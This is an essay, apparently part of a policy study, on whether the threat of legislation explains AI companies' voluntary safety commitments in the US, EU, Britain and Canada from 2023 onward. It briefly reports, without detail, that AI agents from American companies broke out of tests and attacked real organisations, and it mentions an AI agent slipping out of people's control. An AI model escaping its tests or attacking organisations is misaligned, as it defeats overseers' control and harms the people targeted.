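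AI companies' promises will be harder to test in the same way. The economists' studies depended on emissions data that companies had to report by law, but no law required the first seven companies to report anything comparable when they signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Researchers will also lack a comparison group, because nearly every leading American AI developer signed at least one of the promises of 2023 and 2024. In contrast, about nine in ten of the companies that the EPA invited into 33/50 stayed out.

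## What binding rules AI companies could expect in the United States in 2023 and 2024

There is no comparison group for the AI promises, so the case that the threat of legislation was behind them rests largely on what companies could have known when they signed. In the United States, much of this is documented. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text that seven companies agreed to in July 2023, which says they intended to keep the promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

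In the same document, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that in the meantime it would keep taking executive action and pursue bipartisan legislation. At the signing, Biden told the companies' leaders that managing AI's risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action".

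### Why this was not a conditional threat

The White House did not offer to hold off on binding rules if companies kept the eight voluntary commitments. Companies would face an executive order and a push for legislation either way, so by Halfteck's reasoning they had little to gain from complying early.

ACEA, the car-makers' association, had treated its promise as a substitute for regulation, but the AI companies wrote theirs to last only until regulation arrived. The lapse clause mostly protected them from having to satisfy both a promise and a law on the same subject. Because the new rules had only to cover the same issues, a weak law on testing could arguably also have released the companies from a stronger promise to test.

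Biden could not have made a convincing offer of restraint anyway, since Congress decides whether a bill passes. Senators could have made one, but those who commented that week called for legislation instead, according to reactions collected by Axios. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who led a subcommittee on technology, called the pledges "insufficient without new laws". Ed Markey and Amy Klobuchar also said that Congress had to act. Mark Warner wrote to Biden asking him to extend the promises to more AI products, and added that Congress was responsible for making laws.

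Still, a company's promise can make a law less likely even without a deal. Axios described a pattern from the previous eight years of trying to regulate social media, in which lawmakers debated a bill, technology companies made a new promise, and the bill died. Klobuchar had seen this happen to a bill on online political advertising. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggested in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that Congress might be less inclined to rush if companies were "falling in line on their own".

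The size of that effect determines whether signing was a worthwhile way to forestall a law. Suppose that keeping the promises costs a company a tenth of what a law would cost. If cost is its only concern, signing is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of the law by more than ten percentage points, which is a large drop if that chance was only 15% to begin with. If the promises cost a hundredth as much as the law, a drop of just over one point is enough. So the weaker the threat, the cheaper the promises have to be for this explanation to work, and the White House commitments were fairly cheap.

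### The wording beside the car-makers' agreement

The two texts differ on nearly everything that would let a government notice a failure and respond to it.

| | Car-makers, 1998 | White House commitments, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An average of 140 g/km | No measurable level of safety |
| Date | 2008, with an interim range for 2003 | None |
| Monitoring | Joint reports with the European Commission | The companies' own published reports |
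| Responsibility | The industry as a whole | Each company |
| Consequence of failure | The Commission intends to propose a law | None stated |
| End of the promise | The target year | When regulation on the same issues takes effect |

The companies promised to test their models, with "significant attention" to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, a model's use of tools, its ability to copy itself, and harms to society such as bias. They did not say how long the tests should take or what result should stop a release. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) noted that the companies could launch products without outside approval and had only to report risks such as bias, not eliminate them. It also described the package as partly formalizing what the leading companies were already doing.

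Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the main gap in the commitments was the lack of proof that companies had met them. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he asked for ways for companies to show that they had, especially on security, where doing something on paper can fall far short of doing enough.

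The July commitments were also narrow in scope. Promises about particular models covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant better than GPT-4. A company that stayed slightly behind the leader could arguably release one model after another without having to test any of them. Officials changed this for the second group of companies. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), these promises cover any model more powerful than the best one the signing company has produced. Most of the eight newcomers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were far behind the frontier, so the July wording would have committed them to very little.

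The AI commitments were better than the car-makers' agreement in one respect. Each company was responsible for its own conduct rather than for an industry average, so critics could name the ones that fell short. But this is useful only if someone can tell whether a company has kept its promises, and the wording made that difficult.

### What Congress had in hand

When the first seven companies signed, Senate leaders were still planning meetings on AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had launched his "SAFE Innovation Framework" a month earlier, on 21 June 2023. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability, but Schumer called innovation the "north star". In his speech, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he promised a series of "AI Insight Forums"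 that autumn with company executives, scientists and critics, saying ordinary hearings would be too slow. He said senators would work very hard on comprehensive legislation but that "success is not guaranteed". Axios (2023) noted that committee chairs would still have to propose the bills.

Schumer also summarized the free-riding problem. Companies might not add safeguards on their own, he said, "certainly not if their competitors won't be forced to do so". This was an argument for a law, but also a warning to any company thinking of keeping a costly promise while its rivals did not.

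Todd Young, a Republican who worked with Schumer on AI, said in the week of the signing that he expected legislation to come out of the Senate within six months, as Nextgov's *Biden* (2023) reported. He wanted a "light touch". The law firm Morrison Foerster was more doubtful, judging that legislators were still gathering information and were "not close to enacting a national AI law". Axios also thought that getting a bipartisan bill to the president's desk remained extremely difficult. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and Democrats the Senate, so no bill could pass without support from both parties.

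Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on his subcommittee, announced the harshest proposal on 8 September 2023, seven weeks after the first voluntary commitments and four days before the second. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit applicants. Developers would have to disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, the plan would also let people sue AI companies for privacy violations and other harms. It would deny the companies the legal immunity that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

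The framework set out principles without statutory language, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. The framework never became law. It came out after the first seven companies had signed, so it can't explain their decisions, and the eight companies that joined in September had probably agreed to do so before they saw it.

The law firm Mintz (2023) counted over 100 bills mentioning artificial intelligence by September 2023. The VCU Research Institute for Social Equity, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, counts more than 150 AI-related bills in 2023 and 2024, none of them enacted. The number of bills could overstate the threat. Many concerned matters such as how the government should use AI, and would not have bound a company training a large model. Members of Congress also introduce bills to show that they care about a subject, which takes little effort.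 The number enacted is more informative, although the companies could not know it in advance.

### The roadmap of May 2024

Schumer held nine forums. On 15 May 2024 he, Young and two other senators published a 31-page "roadmap" rather than a bill. They called for spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research, and most of their advice to committees was to "consider" or "explore" legislation. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, the roadmap contained "minimal calls for explicit guardrails".

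The senators asked for less on testing than some companies had feared or hoped. According to Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024), they encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not release any that failed to meet industry standards. They also wanted Congress to work out a framework for when testing before release should be compulsory. The companies had already promised to test their models ten months earlier.

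Civil liberties and consumer groups objected to the Senate roadmap's emphasis on innovation, while IBM's chief executive welcomed the roadmap. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for strict rules, complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination". Schumer replied that he had never meant it to be legislation (Frazier, *The Road to Regulating AI*, 2024). He hoped that committees would produce bills that could pass before the end of the year. Mintz thought comprehensive legislation unlikely in that Congress.

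The threat from Congress was therefore at its weakest when companies made their most demanding promise. The Seoul commitments, which included a promise to hold back models that were too risky, came six days after the roadmap. Apple joined the White House commitments two months later. Fear of a federal law explains neither event well. European law, state bills such as those in California, and the prospect of looking bad at an international summit are more plausible explanations.

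### How likely and how severe a federal law was

In July 2023, a company relying on the public record might reasonably have estimated a 10% or 20% chance that a law would bind developers of advanced models by the end of 2024. This range is a guess, and a company with good lobbyists could have made a better estimate. By May 2024, the chance was probably below 5%. In Lyon and Maxwell's example, a drop of that size is enough to end all voluntary effort.

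A law also faced an obstacle in the courts. Nonnecke (2023), then at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* that compulsory disclosure might violate the companies' right to free speech. A court had struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish data about political advertisements, because the law compelled them to speak. Nonnecke concluded that voluntary promises might be the strongest step available in a country where party politics often blocked AI rules. If she was right, firms had even less reason to fear a transparency law than the odds in Congress implied.

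Severity is harder to judge, because the companies disagreed about which laws would hurt them. Blumenthal and Hawley's plan looks severe compared with the promises, mainly because of the lawsuits it would allow. But Microsoft had already said in July that it supported a licensing regime for the most powerful models and a national registry of high-risk systems, so a law creating them would hardly have threatened it. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), an Associated Press report, described how some experts and smaller competitors worried that regulation would favour rich companies that were already ahead, since they could best afford to comply.

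A licensing law might therefore have divided the firms, as the European container standard did. Meta had the most obvious reason to be wary of it. The company had just made the weights of its Llama 2 model available for anyone to download, and Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that a version without safeguards appeared online within a day. A regulator that licensed models based on their safeguards would have had trouble approving a model whose safeguards users could remove. Meta and Microsoft signed the same voluntary commitments, although such a law could have threatened Meta while suiting Microsoft.

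### What the president could do alone

The White House had more control over executive action than over legislation. Officials said in July 2023 that they were developing an executive order, and Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October, 101 days after the first companies made their voluntary commitments.

For companies building advanced models, the most important part of Biden's executive order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform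 well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control.

Companies had to report on:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things, and what the company had done in response.

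Until the Commerce Department settled on its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

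These duties were binding, but they only required companies to inform the government. The order did not make companies get permission to train or release a model. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, a company had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests would have had nothing to hand over. All four subjects closely match items in the July promises.

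In the shadow of hierarchy, a promise normally takes the place of a rule, but here the promise served partly as a first draft of one. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), the White House announced that Apple had signed the commitments and wrote that the order had "built on" them. Officials were still collecting signatures nine months after the order, so they evidently did not think it had triggered the lapse clause.

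The order could also have led to stricter rules. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to recommend ways of regulating models that might help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. Biden also told officials to prepare to make AI safety guidelines compulsory for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. By July 2024, agencies reported that they had completed on time every action due within 270 days, which would have given companies that doubted the administration's seriousness in 2023 good reason to reconsider.

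The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Biden's order stretched the Defense Production Act well beyond its purpose, since earlier presidents had used it for shortages and production crises involving physical goods. Companies might have won if they had sued, but reporting was a small burden, and several had already promised to share safety information with governments. The telephone company Madison River had made a similar calculation when it settled with the Federal Communications Commission. The order was also vulnerable because a new president could cancel it without asking Congress, as Trump did in January 2025.

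### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the only agency that could plausibly punish a company for breaking its promises. Its general authority over unfair and deceptive practices covers AI companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* warned clients that a company that publicly failed to honour the commitments could face a case for deceiving consumers, even though the commitments included no enforcement terms. The FTC had brought such cases over other public promises and had said it would watch what AI companies claimed. Nonnecke added that the testing records and public reports the companies had agreed to produce would give the FTC evidence.

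The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI in July 2023, the month of the signing, so the threat was more than theoretical. Nonnecke and the linguist Emily Bender, two academics who doubted that the voluntary commitments would do much, both named the agency as an effective regulator in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*. Innes and Sam found that companies with a recent enforcement action against them were more likely to join the 33/50 pollution programme, and OpenAI's signature fits that pattern. But six other companies signed too, so the investigation cannot explain much about why companies signed.

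An agency that can punish companies only for breaking promises also gives them a reason to make vague ones. To prove deception, it has to show that a company did something different from what it told the public. That is possible if the company promised to publish a report with each major model, but close to impossible if it promised to "prioritize" research on bias. American website operators had learned in the 1990s that a site with no privacy policy was safer from the FTC than one that broke its policy. The FTC probably made the clearer AI promises somewhat more credible, but it did not help with the vague ones.

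### Two readings of the signatures

One explanation is that the companies thought some regulation was inevitable and signed to shape it. Axios interpreted it this way at the time, writing that most AI companies had accepted that rules were coming and were "getting in early with lawmakers". Technology executives had been publicly asking for regulation, and several had discussed it at the White House in May. BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, said it looked forward to working with Congress on a law. The companies also agreed to a text that described itself as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", which suggests they were not hoping to prevent one. The strategy worked at least in part, since the testing subjects in the executive order closely follow those the companies had accepted. Nonnecke described the companies as wanting to help "develop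 the test by which they will be graded".

The other explanation is that the companies expected Congress not to act. They had watched it fail to regulate social media for years, Schumer had no bill, and the parties shared control of Congress. On this reading, the promises were an easy way to earn goodwill and perhaps make an already unlikely law a little less likely. Bender suspected that the White House, too, turned to promises because a split Congress left it little else to do. If so, the companies could see this as well, which would fit Töller's objection.

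Each explanation fits a different branch of government. The companies had good reason to expect executive action and to try to influence its contents, because officials had announced it and could act without a vote in Congress. They had much less reason to expect a statute. A company could have signed for both reasons, but the record does not support the idea that the companies signed because a severe federal law was close. They gave up little, and the officials who asked them to sign offered nothing in return that a company afraid of such a law would have wanted.

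There is very little evidence of what the AI companies thought. Milor had a car-maker's own archives, but the public evidence on the AI companies from July 2023 consists mainly of prepared statements and reporters' impressions. Bloomberg Government described months of behind-the-scenes lobbying before the announcement, and a May meeting at which Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris warned executives that industry was responsible for the safety of its products. The companies then asked the White House for a further meeting, on cybersecurity. Their willingness to meet officials fits either explanation.

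Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told Bloomberg that officials had to "figure out the next round of commitments as the technologies change". This suggests that he saw voluntary commitments as an ongoing way to govern as well as a stopgap until Congress acted. However, he and other officials also said they would struggle to keep up without a law.

The companies' statements were all approving. Nick Clegg of Meta hoped the commitments would be a model for other governments. Kent Walker of Google linked them to international work by the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Brad Smith of Microsoft went furthest by supporting licensing and a registry. His statement is the best evidence that at least one signer wanted a law, but a company takes very little risk by publicly supporting a law it thinks is unlikely to pass.

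## What binding rules AI companies could expect in Europe, Britain and Canada in 2023 and 2024

The European Union was months away from passing an AI law while American senators were still planning meetings on the subject. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before chatbots became popular. The proposal based its rules on how AI was used, with strict requirements for a program that screens job applicants and almost none for a spam filter. Models such as GPT-4, which have no single use, did not fit this approach.

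On 11 May 2023, two European Parliament committees agreed to put duties on providers of "foundation models", the large models on which companies build many different products, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023). The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and register their models in an EU database.

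Five weeks later, seven companies signed the White House commitments. Lawyers already expected the AI Act to become law around December 2023 or January 2024 and to reach companies outside the EU, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). The act was therefore the binding rule that OpenAI and Google were most likely to face. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, though he took this back within days. The remark suggests he thought the law could be costly, even if he partly meant to pressure legislators.

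The EU's plans still do little to explain the promises companies made in Washington. Nobody in Brussels offered to drop the new duties in return for them, so the threat probably met Halfteck's conditions of credibility and effectiveness but did not depend on what the companies promised.

### The attempt to replace duties with codes

The act nearly lost its duties on foundation models in November 2023, during the final talks between Parliament, the Commission and the Council of Ministers. France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation*). Companies would face no sanctions at first (Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*, 2023). They would publish data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European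 body would draw up guidelines (Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*).

The three governments wanted self-regulation in line with principles from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders had endorsed only weeks before. Their proposal resembled the car-makers' agreement, since the industry would regulate itself first and sanctions might follow later. It is also a clear case of a voluntary code being used to argue against a law, a pattern Klobuchar had complained of in Congress.

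Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules. Mistral had also joined the Bletchley testing arrangements on 2 November. A company can sensibly do both, because a promise that requires little of it strengthens the case that a law is unnecessary.

France, Germany and Italy had a real chance of winning. Four member states can block a law in the Council if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. These three have nearly half of it, so they needed only one ally. On 28 November, AI experts protested to the German government that nobody outside the companies would check whether the companies followed such codes.

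Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept binding duties but put the heaviest on a few companies. Every developer of a general-purpose model (the act's term for what Parliament had called foundation models) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

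| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the act |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives final approval |
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can begin to fine their developers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

### Signing after the law had passed

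The Council held its final vote on the AI Act on the same day that companies made the Seoul commitments. Those commitments could not prevent the law, so the companies could no longer strike the bargain in Segerson and Miceli's model, in which firms voluntarily cut pollution to avoid legislation.

Companies that sold models in Europe had a different reason to sign: they could prepare for duties they already knew about. The Seoul commitments required a published frontier safety framework by February 2025, six months before the duties under the EU's AI Act began. If the testing and paperwork cost €10 million and a company discounts the future by 10% a year, doing the work six months early costs only about €0.5 million extra. In return, the company could take credit for a promise and have a working method to show officials when they filled in the act's details through a code of practice.

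The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers that break their duties. For Google's parent company, which had revenue of about $307 billion in 2023, the maximum would have been about $9 billion. The Commission can also order a model off the European market. The first fines were possible 26 months after the Seoul summit, whereas the car-makers had 14 years. At the same 10% annual discount rate, a euro of cost at the end of those periods was equivalent to 81 cents for a company signing in Seoul, compared with 26 cents for a car-maker in 1998.

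However, the AI Act explains only part of the Seoul text. The Act sets no thresholds at which a company must stop, while the Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits. A company therefore could not say that EU law would soon require this anyway. But each company set its own limits, which made the promise much less demanding.

### Britain's bill that never came

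Britain had no AI law in prospect when it hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley. In a March 2023 white paper, ministers asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles to AI without giving them new legal duties. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said shortly before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate. A company that refused to take part would have risked embarrassment, but its refusal was unlikely to lead to a British law.

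On 6 February 2024, the UK government went a little further in its response to consultation. It kept its non-statutory approach and said it would legislate only when "confident that it's the right thing to do", according to Mayer Brown's *UK Government Response to AI Regulation Consultation* (2024). But it also made a case for "targeted, binding requirements" on developers of highly capable general-purpose models. Ministers thought voluntary measures might come to be "deemed incommensurate to the risk", a phrase quoted in Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation*. They would consider a law if they were not confident that the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.

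This British statement is the closest of all the official statements about the AI promises to the Commission's written threat to the car-makers, because it ties a law to the failure of voluntary action. However, it set no measure of failure and no deadline. The only date was for an update on the work, which Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* expected by the end of 2024. The companies did not seem alarmed. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals 'binding' safety requirements* (2024) found that start-ups were reassured, and a Microsoft executive welcomed the response in the government's announcement, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*.

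The stronger threat of legislation came from the opposition. Baker McKenzie's *Government confirms principles-based approach to regulating AI* (2024) noted that Labour, which was ahead in the polls, had indicated that it wanted a "stronger regulatory framework". Sunak called an election on 22 May 2024, the day after companies signed the Seoul commitments, and Labour won it in July with a majority of more than 150 seats. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its planned laws, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models.

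Unlike Biden, the new British government had the votes to pass an AI law, but it did not pass one. Ministers were due to have a draft bill ready at the end of 2024, and they later promised a consultation. Neither had appeared some 20 months after the 2024 King's Speech, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). The next King's Speech, in 2026, also included no dedicated AI bill, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

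Pressure grew that summer after AI agents from American companies broke out of tests and attacked real organisations. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at the Labour Party conference in late September that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain. A lawyer Breese quoted thought this overstated, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, not a ban.

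The nearest thing to a frontier AI law is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government proposed the clause on 19 October 2026, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators disagreed about how much it would do, and the regulations will settle much of this. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, thought the clause too weak. He described a power to gather information after people lose control of an AI agent. He also wrote that when a minister was asked in the Commons for an example, the minister said he might have to reply by letter. Around the start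 of December, IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming.

### Testing models without a law

The Bletchley arrangements depended on companies giving the British AI Safety Institute (later the AI Security Institute) access to models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). This looked like the failure of voluntary action that ministers had described in February. Asked about it in May, the responsible department pointed to the new Seoul commitments and said they "speak for themselves". The European Commission, by contrast, had responded to a broken promise by proposing a law.

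Access later improved. Whittaker reported in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with the British institute and its American counterpart to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute could offer companies something in return, since it had £360 million of public money and security experts widely cited its findings. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year.

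In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release tests, the first time it had withheld a model, though it reportedly gave American testers access (IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had reportedly asked companies to keep new models from British testers. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). But withholding did not become a general rule. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier, and in December it reported results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2.

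The timing does not fit well with a British legislative threat. Access improved after the 2024 King's Speech, as the theory predicts, but Anthropic handed over Mythos when the promised bill had almost disappeared, and withheld Mythos 5.1 when MPs were demanding a law more insistently than before. The institute's expertise and pressure from the American government explain these changes better. Both are closer to what Börzel calls functional equivalents of hierarchy than to fear of Parliament.

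British ministers then explained in public why they would not legislate. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said in an interview reported in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Britain might lose access to the best models if it forced companies by law to accept independent tests. In this case the threat comes from the foreign companies or their governments. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI law, so something else must have caused the delays and withheld releases there, and a law might have less effect than Reynolds fears. But companies have little reason to believe that a minister will pass a law he has said would be counterproductive.

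Prime Minister Burnham took the same approach as his predecessors. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation while he sought an international agreement through the G20.

### Canada's bridge to a law

Canadian officials were the most open about the link between their voluntary code and planned legislation. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, had been before Parliament since June 2022. In August 2023 the government consulted on a draft code that would help companies comply with the act (Blakes' *Government of Canada requests comments*). François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, launched the final version on 27 September, with immediate effect (Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023)). His ministry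 called it a "critical bridge" to the act (quoted in Insurance Portal's *Canadian artificial intelligence code of conduct is voluntary, says minister*).

The bill looked more likely to pass than anything in Congress. It had passed its second reading in April 2023, and another party had agreed to keep the minority government in office. Baldridge and Sandhu pointed out in *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI* that the code's launch coincided with the start of the bill's review in the House of Commons. A company might reasonably have thought the bill had a better than even chance of passing, though Data Protection Report's *Advances in artificial intelligence legislation in Canada* (2023) did not expect the act to be in force until 2025.

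The bill defined its penalties more clearly than its duties. It allowed fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the most serious offences and 3% for breaches of its ordinary rules. But it covered "high-impact" systems, which the government would define later, and Champagne was still proposing changes that autumn to cover general-purpose AI.

As in the EU, the Canadian government did not offer to drop the law if companies behaved. A Canadian firm that signed was mostly preparing for the law, and perhaps hoping to influence the regulations. Those are good reasons to sign only while a law is expected. Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025 when he announced his resignation, and the bill died. The code stayed in place, and by March 51 organisations had signed it and it was still the main federal means of holding AI developers accountable, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Minister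 Champagne launches Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative AI*.

After the bill died, the code's signatories were promising to do indefinitely what they had agreed to do for a couple of years. In Glachant's model, a firm in this position keeps only the parts of its promise that it has other reasons to keep. Nobody measured compliance with the code, so it is hard to tell whether the signatories did less afterwards.

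### Who could reach the sixteen Seoul signatories

Companies subject to very different laws signed the Seoul commitments. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* calls it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies signed. The home countries below come from TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

| Home country | Signatories | Rules at home in May 2024 |
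|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Reporting duties under Biden's executive order, but no federal statute |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung | Bills pending, but Parliament's term was about to end |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | No general AI law |
| Canada | Cohere | Bill C-27 in committee |
| France | Mistral | The EU's AI Act |
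| China | Zhipu AI | Binding rules on public chatbots since August 2023 |

Britain and South Korea, whose governments announced the promises, could regulate few of these companies as domestic firms. South Korea had two, and Britain had only Google's DeepMind, which is based in London. South Korea's pending bills lapsed about a week after the summit. Its new parliament passed an AI law that December, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for Samsung.

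Zhipu already faced strict regulation in China, where companies had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many public chatbots. But those rules were largely about illegal content and did not require Zhipu to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Zhipu more likely signed because it wanted international standing, or because the Chinese government approved of international contacts, than because it feared a new law.

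The Emirati government hardly needed legislation to get its AI developers to sign. The Technology Innovation Institute is an Abu Dhabi government research body, and the country's national security adviser chaired G42. The United States also had leverage over G42, which needed American chips and had accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft a month before the summit, under security assurances that the American and Emirati governments helped to arrange. Such pressure can secure a signature quickly, but in this case it concerned China's access to technology and had little to do with testing models for dangerous capabilities.

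The EU's act had the widest reach because it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. It could therefore bind the nine American companies as well as Mistral, but it exempts freely downloadable models, such as the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon series, from many duties unless they pose systemic risk.

A company's home government still has powers over it that no foreign legislature has. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* described how the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreigners' access to two of its models, and how the company suspended access for every customer to be sure of complying. No government that hosted a summit had such power over most of the companies it asked to sign.

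Free riding is a danger because an American company that spends heavily to keep its Seoul promise may compete with companies that face no comparable law, and no single legislature can threaten all sixteen signatories with regulation if the group falls short. But in Dawson and Segerson's model, one government can tax every firm in the industry.

The likelihoods in the table are rough guesses based on the public record at the time of each signing. Each is the chance of a rule that would bind developers of advanced models, excluding laws that governments might have passed years later.

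| Promise | Who threatened | With what rule | How likely | How severe | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biden and several senators | An executive order and a federal statute | Order very likely, statute 10% to 20% | Order light, statute possibly heavy | None, since officials planned both anyway |
| Canada's code, September 2023 | The Canadian government | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Better than even | Fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue, but unclear duties | None, since the code was a stopgap |
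| Bletchley arrangements, November 2023 | Nobody in Britain, though the EU was negotiating its act | No British rule; the EU's AI Act | Britain below 5%, EU better than even | Britain unknown, EU heavy | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The EU, and more vaguely both main British parties | The AI Act; a British law on the most powerful models | EU certain, Britain perhaps one in three | EU fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, Britain unknown | EU none; Britain's government, if voluntary measures failed |

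## What companies delivered on the promises of 2023 and 2024

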